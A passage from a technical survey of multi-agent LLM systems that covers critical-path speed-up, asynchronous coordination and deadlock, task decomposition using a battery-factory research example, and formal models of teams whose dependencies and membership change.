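A batch also takes as long as its slowest subagent, and this delay is the easiest of the three problems to measure.

### The cost of the slowest branch

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a web research team whose orchestrator sends a batch of briefs to subagents and resumes only after all their reports return. They measure the team's work in tool-call steps. N_M is the number of orchestrator steps, with each batch delegation counted as one, and N_(g,i) is the number of steps subagent i takes in batch g, excluding the one that returns its report.

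The *sequential cost* is the number of steps the run would take if only one agent could work at a time:

C_seq = N_M + Σ_g Σ_i N_(g,i)

The *critical-path cost* counts only the longest branch of each batch, because the others finish while it is still running:

C_crit = N_M + Σ_g max_i N_(g,i)

The *idealised speed-up* is the ratio of the two:

S = C_seq / C_crit

An orchestrator might use 4 steps and send out one batch of three subagents, which need 5, 6 and 20 steps. Run sequentially, the team takes 4 + 5 + 6 + 20 = 35 steps. If the subagents run in parallel, the critical path is 4 + 20 = 24 steps. The table compares this team with two modified versions of it.

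| Steps in each branch | Sequential cost | Critical-path cost | Idealised speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 20 | 35 | 24 | 1.46 |
| 5, 6, 20, 6, 6 | 47 | 24 | 1.96 |
| 5, 6, 10, 10 | 35 | 14 | 2.50 |

Adding two more six-step branches raises the speed-up from 1.46 to 1.96, but the run still takes 24 steps. The team does 12 more steps of work, which may be useful or may repeat what the other subagents found. Splitting the 20-step branch into two branches of 10 shortens the run to 14 steps, but only if neither half needs the other's result and the split creates no extra work.

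Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate the speed-up, so they report it alongside accuracy, critical-path cost and total tokens. They also stress that the ratio does not measure elapsed time. Every step counts as one, whether it takes a second or a minute, and the formulas leave out delays from communication and from competition for the same computers. A five-step branch that waits for a slow website could finish after the 20-step one.

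The average speed-ups they measured on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, were modest, ranging from 1.35 to 1.71. The highest came from a model trained with their own method, LEAD-RL. In a run with a speed-up of 1.71, about 58% of all steps lie on the critical path. Models with similar speed-ups can still have critical paths of very different lengths. Two untrained models, Qwen3.8-Max and Ling-3-Flash, had speed-ups of 1.67 and 1.69, but their critical paths averaged 159 and 251 steps per question.

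### How asynchronous current teams are

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) questions whether LLM teams are asynchronous, arguing that their agents mostly run in strict sequences or in parallel, and seldom as independent processes. It describes truly concurrent systems as ones that make no assumption about when a task starts or ends. An agent in such a system must handle new data that arrives while it is still processing earlier data, for example by storing the new data or asking the sender to wait.

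La Malfa and colleagues looked for publications from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous interaction between LLM agents. They found 22, and cite a list of more than 1,400 articles on LLM teams for comparison. They say even those 22 relied on conversations and on software not designed for asynchrony. Their main example of such software is AutoGen, a popular Microsoft framework. It supports asynchronous calls, but developers must define them for each action and event, which makes bugs more likely. La Malfa and colleagues would prefer frameworks in which agents are asynchronous by default and sequential steps are the exception.

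Their count is weak evidence about commercial products, and it ends before most of the systems discussed here appeared. The distinction between parallel and asynchronous work is still useful, though. The team that Wu and colleagues describe, from November 2026, is a clear example of parallel work with a shared stopping point. Each subagent in a batch works at its own pace, but the orchestrator is idle until the last one reports, so it can't redirect a subagent or act on an early finding. Each batch is, in effect, one shared time step of variable length.

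The 1,000 agents in the Fermat experiment are a better counterexample. They could claim a task, finish it and claim another while the rest were still working, and they left notes that others could read at any time. La Malfa and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to some current teams but not all. Waiting for a batch can also help, because an orchestrator can compare all the reports before it commits to a next step, and a designer has fewer possible orders of events to test.

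### Explicit waiting in SyncPlan

A team can also run asynchronously and have its agents wait only where the task requires it. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tries this with a single language model that plans for several simple game-playing agents. In one call, the model writes a list of actions for each agent. The lists can include steps that make an agent wait until another agent starts or completes a given step, or until something in the game meets a condition, such as a pot of soup being ready. Ordinary software checks the condition at every frame of the game, and a wait step blocks only the agent that has reached it.

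The idea and its main danger, deadlock, both come from operating systems. If agent 1 is waiting for agent 2 while agent 2 is waiting for agent 1, neither will ever move. To prevent this, the software keeps a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. Before adding an arrow, it checks whether the arrow would close a loop. If so, it prompts the language model for a new plan.

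A small neural network estimates the probability that the current plan no longer fits the situation, and the language model replans when this probability exceeds 0.7. The network's inputs are the objects and characters that the plan's remaining steps refer to, their current state, and how that state has changed over the last three frames.

The researchers fine-tuned the planning model on example plans and then trained it by reinforcement learning. They tested it in Overcooked, a game where two cooks make and deliver soup. In three of the four settings they disturbed the game, for example by making a cook drop an item. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the team completed its task. Population-based training, the strongest of the older methods they tried, is a form of reinforcement learning that uses no language model.

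| Setting | SyncPlan | Best other LLM planner | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination map, undisturbed | 96.1 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Coordination map, disturbed | 93.0 | 71.5 | 88.7 |
| Ring map, disturbed | 88.3 | 76.0 | 96.2 |
| Symmetric map, disturbed | 100 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

SyncPlan's average lead over the best LLM planner is 10.6 percentage points by the figures in the paper's table, though the introduction gives 12.2. SyncPlan ran in 4 to 9 seconds, roughly 0.6% of the 13 to 23 minutes that the fastest existing LLM planner took. The abstract's figure of less than 0.05% for existing LLM planners is true of the two slowest, which took hours. Population-based training took only about a quarter of a second, and it won on the ring map.

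Replanning only when necessary seems to matter a great deal. On the disturbed coordination map, the trained system completed 94.1% of tasks in a separate set of trials. Without the staleness detector, it completed 82.3%, although the margins of error overlap. With replanning at fixed intervals instead of the detector, it completed only 23.5%, because new plans kept interrupting half-finished ones. An orchestrator that reconsiders the whole task after every report could have the same problem.

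The evidence for the wait steps themselves is weaker. You et al. compared versions with and without the detector and each stage of training, but their main experiments include no version without wait steps. In Honor of Kings, a game between two teams of five, the fully trained SyncPlan completed 86.3% of its tasks, while the best rival, DPT-Agent, completed 68.7% with one language model and 71.4% with another. Before any training, SyncPlan led DPT-Agent by only about three points with either model, so most of its advantage in that game came from training.

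Wait steps also depend on conditions that software can check, such as "the pot is ready" or "subagent 4 has returned its report". If an LLM team must wait for a condition that software can't check, such as "subagent 4 has found enough evidence", a model or a person has to decide when the wait is over.

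## How work is divided: fixed roles and decomposition during the task

In classical MARL, the designer usually fixes the number of agents, their possible actions and the reward before training starts, so any division of labour has to emerge from learning within those limits. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's two robots learned to take one trash can each, but the designers had supplied the robots, the cans and the list of subtasks. An LLM orchestrator that creates a new subagent halfway through a job changes both the number of agents and the list of subtasks.

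### Roles that agents learn

Many MARL methods train one network for all agents, which speeds up learning but makes it harder for agents to specialise. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong et al., 2020) compares this to Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin takes up to eighteen different tasks. A single shared policy would have to learn all of them. But if every worker had a separate policy, workers with similar jobs could not learn from one another's experience.

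ROMA represents each agent's role as a list of numbers. At every time step, one network turns the agent's current observation into a probability distribution over roles, and the agent draws its role from that distribution. A second network turns the role into the parameters of the agent's own policy. Agents with similar roles therefore behave similarly and share what they learn, although nobody has named or described the roles.

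Without further constraints, an agent's role could change erratically, or all agents could end up with the same one. ROMA adds two terms to the training objective to prevent this. One favours roles that match an agent's behaviour over time, which keeps them stable. The other applies to every pair of agents i and j, and in simplified form it asks that

I(ρᵢ; τⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > U

Here I(ρᵢ; τⱼ) measures how much agent i's role reveals about agent j's history of observations and actions, d is a learned measure of how much the two agents' histories differ, and U is a threshold. Two agents can meet the condition by having similar roles or by behaving differently. Training also keeps the number of dissimilar pairs low, so the team tends to settle on a small set of distinct roles.

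In one StarCraft II battle, the roles initially depended on the units' positions, which helped the team form an arc facing the enemy. By the eighth time step, the roles depended on the units' remaining health, and the team was protecting its injured units.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) divides labour by restricting which actions each agent can take. A network first learns to predict how each action affects the agent's next observation and the team's reward. An algorithm then groups actions with similar effects into sets, one for each role. For example, one role might consist of attacks on one type of enemy. Every few time steps, a shared role selector gives each agent a role based on that agent's history. The agent can use only that role's actions until the next selection.

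RODE beat the other methods on 10 of 14 StarCraft II maps, including all nine of the harder ones. Its policies also transferred to battles with three times as many agents, so a MARL policy need not depend on one team size. However, RODE fixes its roles early in training. It learns the actions' effects from about 50,000 samples, then keeps the same action groups for the rest of a run of about two million steps. Agents can switch between roles, but they can't create one for a job that did not come up in training.

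### Bidding for tasks

An older method lets agents negotiate who does what while the system runs, without any learning. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers in which no single machine has enough information to solve the whole problem. A machine that needs a task done becomes the task's *manager* and sends out an announcement that briefly describes the task and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle machines rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager awards the task to the most suitable bidder, which becomes the *contractor*.

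Smith's main example is a simulated sensor network that tracks vehicles. Node 25, the manager, announces that it needs signal data from sensors in area A. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1, and node 25 awards it a contract to supply data from S1 and S2. The manager chooses a mix of sensors that covers its whole area, while each sensor node chooses the nearest manager.

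These roles apply to individual contracts, so a machine can be a manager under one contract and a contractor under another at the same time. A contractor can split its task, announce the parts and manage the machines that win them. Task allocation during the run, subcontracting and hierarchies that form as needed are therefore much older than LLM agent teams.

A contract net's task announcement resembles an orchestrator's brief, but someone has to program the contract net for each type of task, including how to rank announcements and compare bids. An orchestrator can write a brief for a task that nobody anticipated. It usually assigns work without asking for bids, which makes sense when every subagent runs the same model with the same tools, because their bids would be nearly identical. Bidding is more useful when agents differ in abilities, information or workload.

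### Decomposition step by step

An orchestrator has to both define the tasks and assign them to agents. The battery example shows the usual steps, although a real orchestrator may combine several of them in one response.

1. Read the request. The user wants to compare ten companies' plans for new factories. The orchestrator has to settle what the user left open, such as whether an extension to an existing plant counts.

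2. Propose subtasks. The orchestrator could split the work by company, by region or by type of fact. It chooses companies, because one press release often gives a plant's location, capacity and opening date together. If one subagent looked for capacities and another for dates, both would read the same documents.

3. Draw the dependency graph. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's result. The ten research subtasks, R1 to R10, have no arrows between them. Each has an arrow to U, which converts the figures to the same units, and U has an arrow to W, which writes the comparison. The graph must not contain a loop, which would cause a deadlock.

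4. Write the briefs. Each one names a company, the facts to find, acceptable sources, the form of the report and when to give up.

5. Run what is ready. A subtask is ready when every subtask with an arrow into it is complete, so R1 to R10 can all start at once. Ordinary software can handle this step. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a short loop that asks the task graph what is ready, runs agents on it and repeats until nothing is pending. The slides recommend code for control flow that is known in advance and models for judgement.

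6. Check the reports. At minute six, R7 comes back without capacities or opening dates, because company 7 is the one that sold its factories. The subagent did its job, but the subtask failed, since the comparison still lacks the figures. If a website had been down, the orchestrator could have tried again later. Here a second attempt would give the same answer.

7. Revise the graph. The orchestrator adds R11, which looks into the buyer, with an arrow from R7 to R11 and another from R11 to U. The brief for R11 includes the names of the plants from R7's report. The other nine subtasks carry on. R7 and R11 together take 22 minutes, longer than the slowest of the original ten, so they are now on the critical path.

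8. Combine the results. The orchestrator can start converting figures before the last report arrives. It also has to decide whether the buyer's plants belong under company 7 or in a row of their own, and to tell the user about the sale. Anthropic's research tool has a separate agent for citations, according to The Decoder.

9. Stop. Some companies may never have published an opening date, so "stop when the table is full" is not a safe rule. When Anthropic's developers watched simulated runs of their research agents, they saw some agents keep going after they had enough results, as ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* recounts.

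This procedure differs most from ROMA and RODE in its sixth and seventh steps. ROMA and RODE can reassign agents when a battle changes, but neither can add a subtask or an agent to the problem.

### An early explicit design

Yu, Ding and Sato (2025), in *DynTaskMAS*, built much of this procedure into software in March 2025. Their system has four components:

- A task graph generator splits a task until the pieces reach a preset size, links them in a dependency graph and updates the graph when something changes.
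- An execution engine ranks the subtasks that are ready and sends them to available agents.
- A context manager stores shared information and passes each update to the agents that seem to need it.
- A workflow manager monitors speed and load, and adjusts the workflow and the computing resources.

The rule for updating the graph is G_(t+1) = U(G_t, Δ_t), where G_t is the graph at time t, Δ_t is the set of changes and U is the function that applies them. In the battery example, Δ_t would contain R11 and its two arrows. The rule doesn't specify how the system should detect that it needs R11, which is the hard part. Within each task, the published pseudocode draws an arrow from each subtask to every later one in the list. Taken literally, this would make the subtasks run one at a time, so the tested system presumably used a looser rule.

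The context manager calculates an update's relevance to an agent by dividing the number of tags they share by the number of different tags they have in total. Suppose the news of the sale has the tags "company 7", "factories", "sale" and "buyer", while company 3's subagent has "company 3", "factories" and "capacity". They share one tag out of six, so the relevance is 0.17. With a threshold of 0.3, that subagent would not receive the news, even if company 3 had been planning a plant with company 7.

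Every agent in the experiments ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The table compares DynTaskMAS with "traditional processing", which in the paper's case study means running the subtasks one after another.

| Subtasks | Traditional | DynTaskMAS | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 4.7 s | 3.7 s | 21.3% |
| 20–30 | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 27.6% |
| 50 or more | 18.5 s | 12.4 s | 33.0% |

Throughput rose from 12.3 tasks per second with 4 agents to 42.7 with 16, a 3.47-fold increase. With 32 agents, eight times the original number, it reached 76.4, or 6.21 times the original rate. In a travel-planning test, use of the available computing resources rose from 65% to 88%, and coordination time fell from 850 to 320 milliseconds.

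These results measure speed, and even the best is only about 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. Yu and colleagues did not score the quality of the answers, so the experiments cannot show whether the system divided the tasks well, since a plan that omits necessary work could also finish sooner. They also did not report a test in which new information forced the graph to change. The travel planner had seven agents with preset specialities, such as transport, accommodation and food, so its roles were as fixed as those in much of classical MARL.

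Later systems, such as Anthropic's research tool, let the orchestrator's model make more of the decisions about how to divide work, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator to make them. SyncPlan added a detector for outdated plans, and Liao and colleagues included dependencies between agents in their formal model, Flex-MG.

### Robots that divide changing tasks

*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) returns to something closer to a contract net because its agents have different bodies. Its teams combine an arm fixed to a table, a wheeled robot that can only move and look, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a drone. Each robot has its own LLM planner. The team must find objects scattered around a simulated home and then pack them, sort them by colour or stack them into a sandwich.

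The robots first describe their abilities to one another. Each then proposes a division of labour and gives a short speech asking to lead. The robots vote, and if repeated votes produce no clear winner, a separate LLM picks one. During the task, the leader's plan guides everyone, but each robot chooses its own actions based on what it has observed, done and heard from the others. At fixed intervals, all the robots summarise their progress and the leader updates the plan.

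The team has a leader but no central planner that issues every action. MARL has a precedent for this too. Yu and colleagues cite SOG, a 2022 method in which agents elect "conductors" to cope with changes in the team. The paper also models its task as an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which sending a message is one of the possible actions.

To test how well the teams adapt, the researchers changed the situation five steps into a task. They switched the target objects, closed an area to one robot, added a robot or disconnected one without warning. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system completed within 30 steps, averaged over the results in the paper. COHERENT uses one central LLM to command all the robots, and CoELA is an earlier decentralised system. The researchers ran DynaHMRC separately with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model that they fine-tuned on 30,390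 example decisions from their simulator.

| Change | COHERENT | CoELA | DynaHMRC, GPT-4o | DynaHMRC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goals | 50.8 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| Closed area | 67.9 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 98.2 |
| Robot joins | 63.9 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 87.4 |
| Robot leaves | 55.6 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 79.2 |

Both versions of DynaHMRC beat the central planner after every kind of change. When DynaHMRC and CoELA both used GPT-4o, DynaHMRC led by one to eight points in three cases and trailed slightly when a robot left. Most of its larger leads came from fine-tuning rather than from how the team was organised. Having a leader still helped, since without one the fine-tuned system's success rate fell by 4 points when a robot left and by 20 when the goals changed. Removing feedback about whether actions had worked had a larger effect, lowering the rate by 22 to 45 points across the four changes.

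The fine-tuned model did worse than GPT-4o only when the goal changed. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its efficiency. A fast team has stacked more of the sandwich by the time the bottom ingredient changes, so it has more to take apart. An orchestrator that launches all its subagents at once runs a similar risk, because a change of plan can waste more finished work.

The researchers also ran eight trials per system with three real robots. The fine-tuned version succeeded in all eight, the GPT-4o version in five and CoELA in four. Some of the failures they recorded involved the division of labour. A drone might ask the arm fixed to the table to open a refrigerator it cannot reach. A mobile robot with an arm might wait for a teammate to finish exploring instead of joining the search, because the plan assigned exploration to the teammate.

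### Where decomposition goes wrong

In the battery example, two of the ten research subtasks might cover companies that are building a plant together. Both subagents would report the plant's full capacity, and the comparison would count it twice. The graph has no arrow between the two subtasks because the orchestrator did not know about any joint project when it drew the graph. The orchestrator could reduce the risk by asking every subagent to name each plant's co-owners.

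Hidden dependencies are especially common in programming, where one change can affect code elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* warned that teams were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and that most coding offered fewer parallel tasks than research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on teams of 10 to 80 agents that built a game in a shared code repository. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the main version fell steeply as teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the code stops agents from overwriting one another as they work, but the UT Austin slides add that "isolation does not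 fix task coupling".

Vague briefs are easier to fix. Another set of UT Austin slides compares two briefs for the same research. Under the vague one, a subagent must research subagents, report what matters and be thorough. Under the better one, it must look for measured costs of agent teams in official Anthropic sources and report at most five claims, each with a link and the exact supporting passage. It must not survey products, and it must stop at three sources. The slides also note that a role name such as "researcher" doesn't define success or set a boundary. Anthropic's game experiment gives this some support, since prescribing roles or appointing a "CEO" made little difference, although the games were bad under every prompt.

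Early versions of Anthropic's research tool let the lead agent write very short briefs, and the subagents duplicated searches and left gaps. Agents that run the same model are prone to duplicate work because they tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

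A system can prevent some duplication by making agents claim tasks. In the UT Austin slides, an agent claims a task by creating a folder with the task's name. The operating system lets only one agent create the folder, and any other agent that tries has to pick another task. This works only if the tasks do not overlap. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, observes that even in a well-run team, each extra agent repeats some work and gives the orchestrator more results to reconcile.

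Subagents also lose information when they turn a long search into a short report. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, describes search as compression, with subagents condensing what they find for the lead agent. A subagent might read 150,000 tokens and return 500, choosing what to include while knowing little beyond its own brief. For example, a footnote in company 3's filing might mention that its new plant depends on a supplier that company 9 is about to buy. Company 3's subagent has no reason to report this, and the orchestrator wouldn't know to ask about it.

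Anthropic measured a similar loss among agents of equal standing. It gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to just one agent each favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing the facts.

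The better brief asks for exact passages, which lets the orchestrator check a claim without repeating the search. Longer reports preserve more but take up more of the orchestrator's context window. Ten reports of 15,000 tokens each would total 150,000 tokens, as many as the subagent in the example started with.

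## Formal models for dependencies and a changing set of agents

When the orchestrator in the battery example learned that company 7 had sold its factories, it added a subtask, two arrows in the dependency graph and an agent. The basic Dec-POMDP, in which a fixed set of agents choose actions simultaneously, does not explicitly represent any of these additions. Several recent models try to do so.

### Dependencies between actions

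Liao and colleagues propose a *flexible Markov game*, or Flex-MG, with eight parts:

⟨V, N, S, A, T, R, γ, D⟩

The states S, joint actions A, transitions T, rewards R and discount factor γ have their usual meanings. V is the vocabulary of tokens from which agents build their actions, and N is the set of agents, now with some order among them. The dependency function D is new. D(aⁱ, aʲ) is 1 if agent j's action depends on agent i's, and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, agent j receives agent i's action as part of its input, for example as text added to its prompt.

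Suppose a planner, two workers and a checker are writing a program that charts electricity use. In step 1, the planner outlines the program. Worker 1 then writes the code that loads the data, worker 2 writes the code that draws the charts, and the checker tests both. Each row of the matrix represents the agent that acts, and each column represents an agent that needs that action.

| Step 1 | Planner | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Checker |
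|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worker 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checker finds that the two workers used different date formats. In step 2, worker 1 changes its code, worker 2 adapts to the new version, and the checker tests both parts again. None of these agents needs anything further from the planner.

| Step 2 | Planner | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Checker |
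|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column lists one agent's extra inputs, so the matrices translate directly into policies. The probability of a joint action is

Step 1: π(a | s) = π_P(a_P | s) × π₁(a₁ | s, a_P) × π₂(a₂ | s, a_P) × π_C(a_C | s, a₁, a₂)

Step 2: π(a | s) = π_P(a_P | s) × π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × π_C(a_C | s, a₁, a₂)

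If every entry is 0, the extra inputs disappear and each factor becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | s), so the agents choose their actions independently, as in classical MARL. Recovering a Dec-POMDP also requires replacing the full state s with each agent's own history, because the Flex-MG tuple contains no observations.

The checker's complaint reaches worker 1 through the state at the start of step 2. It cannot reach worker 1 through D in step 1, because that would create a loop and cause a deadlock. Liao and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator or a routing mechanism could set D at each step, but the definition includes no rule for choosing it. N stays fixed, so Flex-MG can rearrange a team but cannot add a member.

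MARL researchers have studied the same kind of dependency. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) writes a joint policy as a product in which each agent's factor depends on the state and on the actions of certain other agents, and it too rules out loops.

In one example, three agents each choose action 0 or action 1. The team earns 2 if all choose 0, and 1.2 if all choose 1. Independent agents can get stuck at 1.2, because none gains by switching alone. With arrows from agent 1 to agent 2 and from agent 2 to agent 3, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. With arrows from agents 1 and 3 to agent 2, the team can still get stuck, because if only one neighbour switches, agent 2 cannot match both. Both graphs have two arrows, so where the arrows go matters as well as how many there are.

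Ding and colleagues also prove that a few arrows are enough under certain conditions. Suppose the team's value is a sum of terms that each involve two agents, and the agents decide in a fixed order. Each agent then needs to know the actions of only those earlier agents that share a term with it or with any later agent. If every agent responds as well as possible to whatever it might see, the joint policy is optimal. The proof assumes that all agents see the full state and that the designer knows which pairs of agents affect each other. An orchestrator often doesn't know which pairs do. In the battery example, it did not know that two companies might be building a plant together.

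The model of Liao and colleagues allows parallel workflows, but their training method treats every workflow as a sequence, based on the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem. The two workers would therefore have an order even in step 1, when neither needs the other. Liao and colleagues leave training on general parallel graphs to future work because they say it would need a more complex objective to deal with off-policy problems, which arise when a policy learns from data that outdated policies produced.

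### A changing set of agents

Zhang's model, the *dynamic Dec-POMDP*, lets the team itself change. It has eight parts, (I_t, S, A(·), A_spawn, P, Ω, r, γ). Four of them differ from the ordinary Dec-POMDP:

- I_t is the set of agents that exist at time t.
- S now includes the current number of agents.
- A(i, ρᵢ, h_t) is the set of actions open to agent i, given its role ρᵢ and the history h_t of the run. An agent can therefore gain or lose a tool without becoming a different agent.
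- A_spawn contains the actions spawn(role, context), which creates an agent, and despawn(i), which removes agent i. Only the orchestrator can use them.

P, Ω, r and γ are the transition function, the observation function, the team reward and the discount factor.

The battery team starts with an orchestrator and ten subagents, so I₀ has 11 members. If the harness removes each subagent once it has reported, seven agents remain after the fourth report at minute six. The orchestrator then chooses spawn(researcher, names of the plants sold), which brings the total to eight. The joint action has one entry per agent, so its length falls from 11 to seven and then rises to eight.

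Taken literally, Zhang's definition limits the orchestrator to actions in A_spawn, which contains no action for combining reports or answering the user. The record of a run does include such events, so the definition is presumably meant more loosely.

That record is the *orchestration trace*, which Zhang defines as a graph G = (V, E, ℓ_V, ℓ_E). V is a set of events, and E contains an arrow wherever one event depends on another. The label ℓ_V gives each event's agent, role and content, and ℓ_E gives the type of each arrow. Part of the battery team's trace would look like this:

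| Event | What happens | Type | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator decides to research ten companies | Decision | – |
| 2 | It creates subagent 7 | Creation | 1 |
| 3 | Subagent 7 searches for news of company 7 | Tool call | 2 |
| 4 | Subagent 7 reports the sale | Return | 3 |
| 5 | The orchestrator decides to research the buyer | Decision | 4 |
| 6 | It creates subagent 11 | Creation | 5 |
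| 7 | Subagent 11 searches the buyer's filings | Tool call | 6 |
| 8 | Subagent 11 reports the opening dates | Return | 7 |
| 9 | The orchestrator combines the reports | Aggregation | 8 and the other returns |

The sixth type of event is a message between agents. This trace has none, but it would have one if the orchestrator had sent a correction to a subagent that was still working. Unlike a dependency graph, which is a plan, a trace records what happened, including which events resulted from the team's own decisions. For example, events 6 to 8 happened only because the orchestrator decided to research the buyer.

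An ordinary Dec-POMDP run is the special case in which no event creates an agent, the number of agents stays at n, and the events form a sequence of states and joint actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …).

The changing team also affects how to define value. Many MARL methods train a critic on a state and joint action of fixed size, and here neither has one. Zhang therefore defines value in terms of the trace so far, G≤t:

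V(G≤t) = E[r_t + γV(G≤t+1) | G≤t]

Suppose the comparison earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. After subagent 7 reports the sale, the orchestrator creates subagent 11 with probability 0.8. The comparison is correct with probability 0.9 if the orchestrator creates subagent 11 and 0.4 if it does not. The trace's value just after the report is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If subagent 7 had reported ordinary figures, the value might have been 0.95 with the same seven agents, so the number of agents alone would predict the value poorly.

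Zhang presents the model as a way to organise research and audit runs, and states that it offers no new solution concept, no proof of equivalence to older models with changing agents, and no convergence result. It also remains open which features of a long trace a critic would need. The model's most practical product is a standard file format for traces, which Zhang published with an example and a program that checks whether files follow the format.

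### Changing permissions and memory

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, goes further and names actions for changing almost every part of a team. The vocabulary, from July 2026, describes a system by its agents, the operations that exist, who may communicate with whom, who may use which operation, the shared state, the control policy, the starting conditions and the evaluator. During a run, an action can be a permitted operation, a message, a change to the system's structure, or a halt. The structural changes include these:

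| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| SPAWN, KILL | Add or retire an agent |
| FORK, JOIN | Split the run into independent branches, or merge them |
| GRANT, REVOKE | Allow or forbid an agent to use an operation |
| CONSOLIDATE | Save a run's result where later runs can use it |
| REWRITE-POLICY | Replace the rules that control the run |

Zhang's model lets an agent's permissions change but has no separate action for changing them. GRANT represents the change as an event with a time and a recipient. CONSOLIDATE has effects that last beyond the run. In Engram, one of the ten systems Akhbari describes, an agent works until it stops making progress. The system then saves a digest of the agent's findings (CONSOLIDATE), discards the agent (KILL) and starts a new one that can read the digest (SPAWN).

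None of the ten systems uses GRANT or REVOKE during a run. Glia comes closest, but it sets unequal permissions in advance. Its supervisor has no tools and reviews the work of a researcher that has all of them. Akhbari attributes the absence of GRANT and REVOKE to practical constraints, since changing a prompt is easier than building software that can change permissions safely.

In the same vocabulary, an agent must have a private memory that persists across its turns, while a single call to a model with a fixed role is an operation. The battery subagents qualify as agents because each keeps its own context through many searches, even though the orchestrator could treat it as a search tool. A checker that starts afresh for every document would not qualify.

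Unlike Zhang's trace, Akhbari's record of a run is a sequence with one acting agent per step. It shows the order of events but does not directly show which events depended on which.

A Dec-POMDP includes a transition function, but MARL methods such as QMIX learn from sampled experience without being given it. Akhbari therefore overstates the contrast with MARL in saying that Dec-POMDPs assume an accessible transition function while LLM agents act in a world that nobody has modelled. Akhbari's other main contrast, that a Dec-POMDP fixes its agents and actions at the start, accurately describes the notation.

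### Whether these are new problems

A model can have new notation without describing a new kind of problem. An ordinary Dec-POMDP can represent the battery team if the designer sets some limits:

1. Choose a maximum number of agents, say 100, and give each a numbered slot.
2. Record in the state which slots are active. An inactive slot receives an empty observation and can only "do nothing".
3. Make "activate slot 11 with this brief" one of the orchestrator's ordinary actions. The transition function marks the slot as active, and the brief becomes its first observation.
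4. Let a waiting agent "do nothing" until the result it needs appears in its observations. One step of a Flex-MG becomes several ticks, with the planner acting in the first, the workers in the second and the checker in the third.
5. Record permissions in the state as well, and have the transition function ignore forbidden tool calls.

CONSOLIDATE fits if the designer treats several runs as one long episode. Free text fits too if its length is capped, because the number of possible briefs is then finite, though enormous. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (October 2026) models a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of agents, a length limit on each response, and messages as part of the agents' actions.

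MARL researchers already use a version of this construction for agents that die or appear during a task. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) describe how a dead agent enters an absorbing state, where it stays until the task ends and its actions have no effect. They call this representation straightforward but argue against using it for training.

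One of their reasons is that filler slows learning. They trained small neural networks to average up to ten numbers, with a filler value in place of each missing one. An ordinary network needed more training when the amount of filler could vary more. A network with an attention mechanism, which processed only the numbers present, learned faster and coped better with the variation.

Unused slots would be a much bigger problem for an LLM team than for a typical MARL benchmark. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), an agent is dead in only about 20% of time steps on most StarCraft maps. With 100 slots, the battery team would start with 89 empty.

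Cohen and colleagues point out that the maximum is also arbitrary when agents can create other agents. Kimi K2.5 could use up to 100 subagents, and Zhang reports that its successor, K2.6, can use 300. A critic with inputs for exactly 100 subagents would not fit the newer system.

If all 100 slots are active and each agent has k possible actions, there are k¹⁰⁰ joint actions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹ when k = 5. If only 11 agents are active and the other 89 can only do nothing, there are 5¹¹, or about 49 million. A central planner therefore cannot compare every joint action for a full team, but many MARL methods never make that comparison. In a VDN, each agent picks the best of its own five actions, so 100 agents need only 500 values in total.

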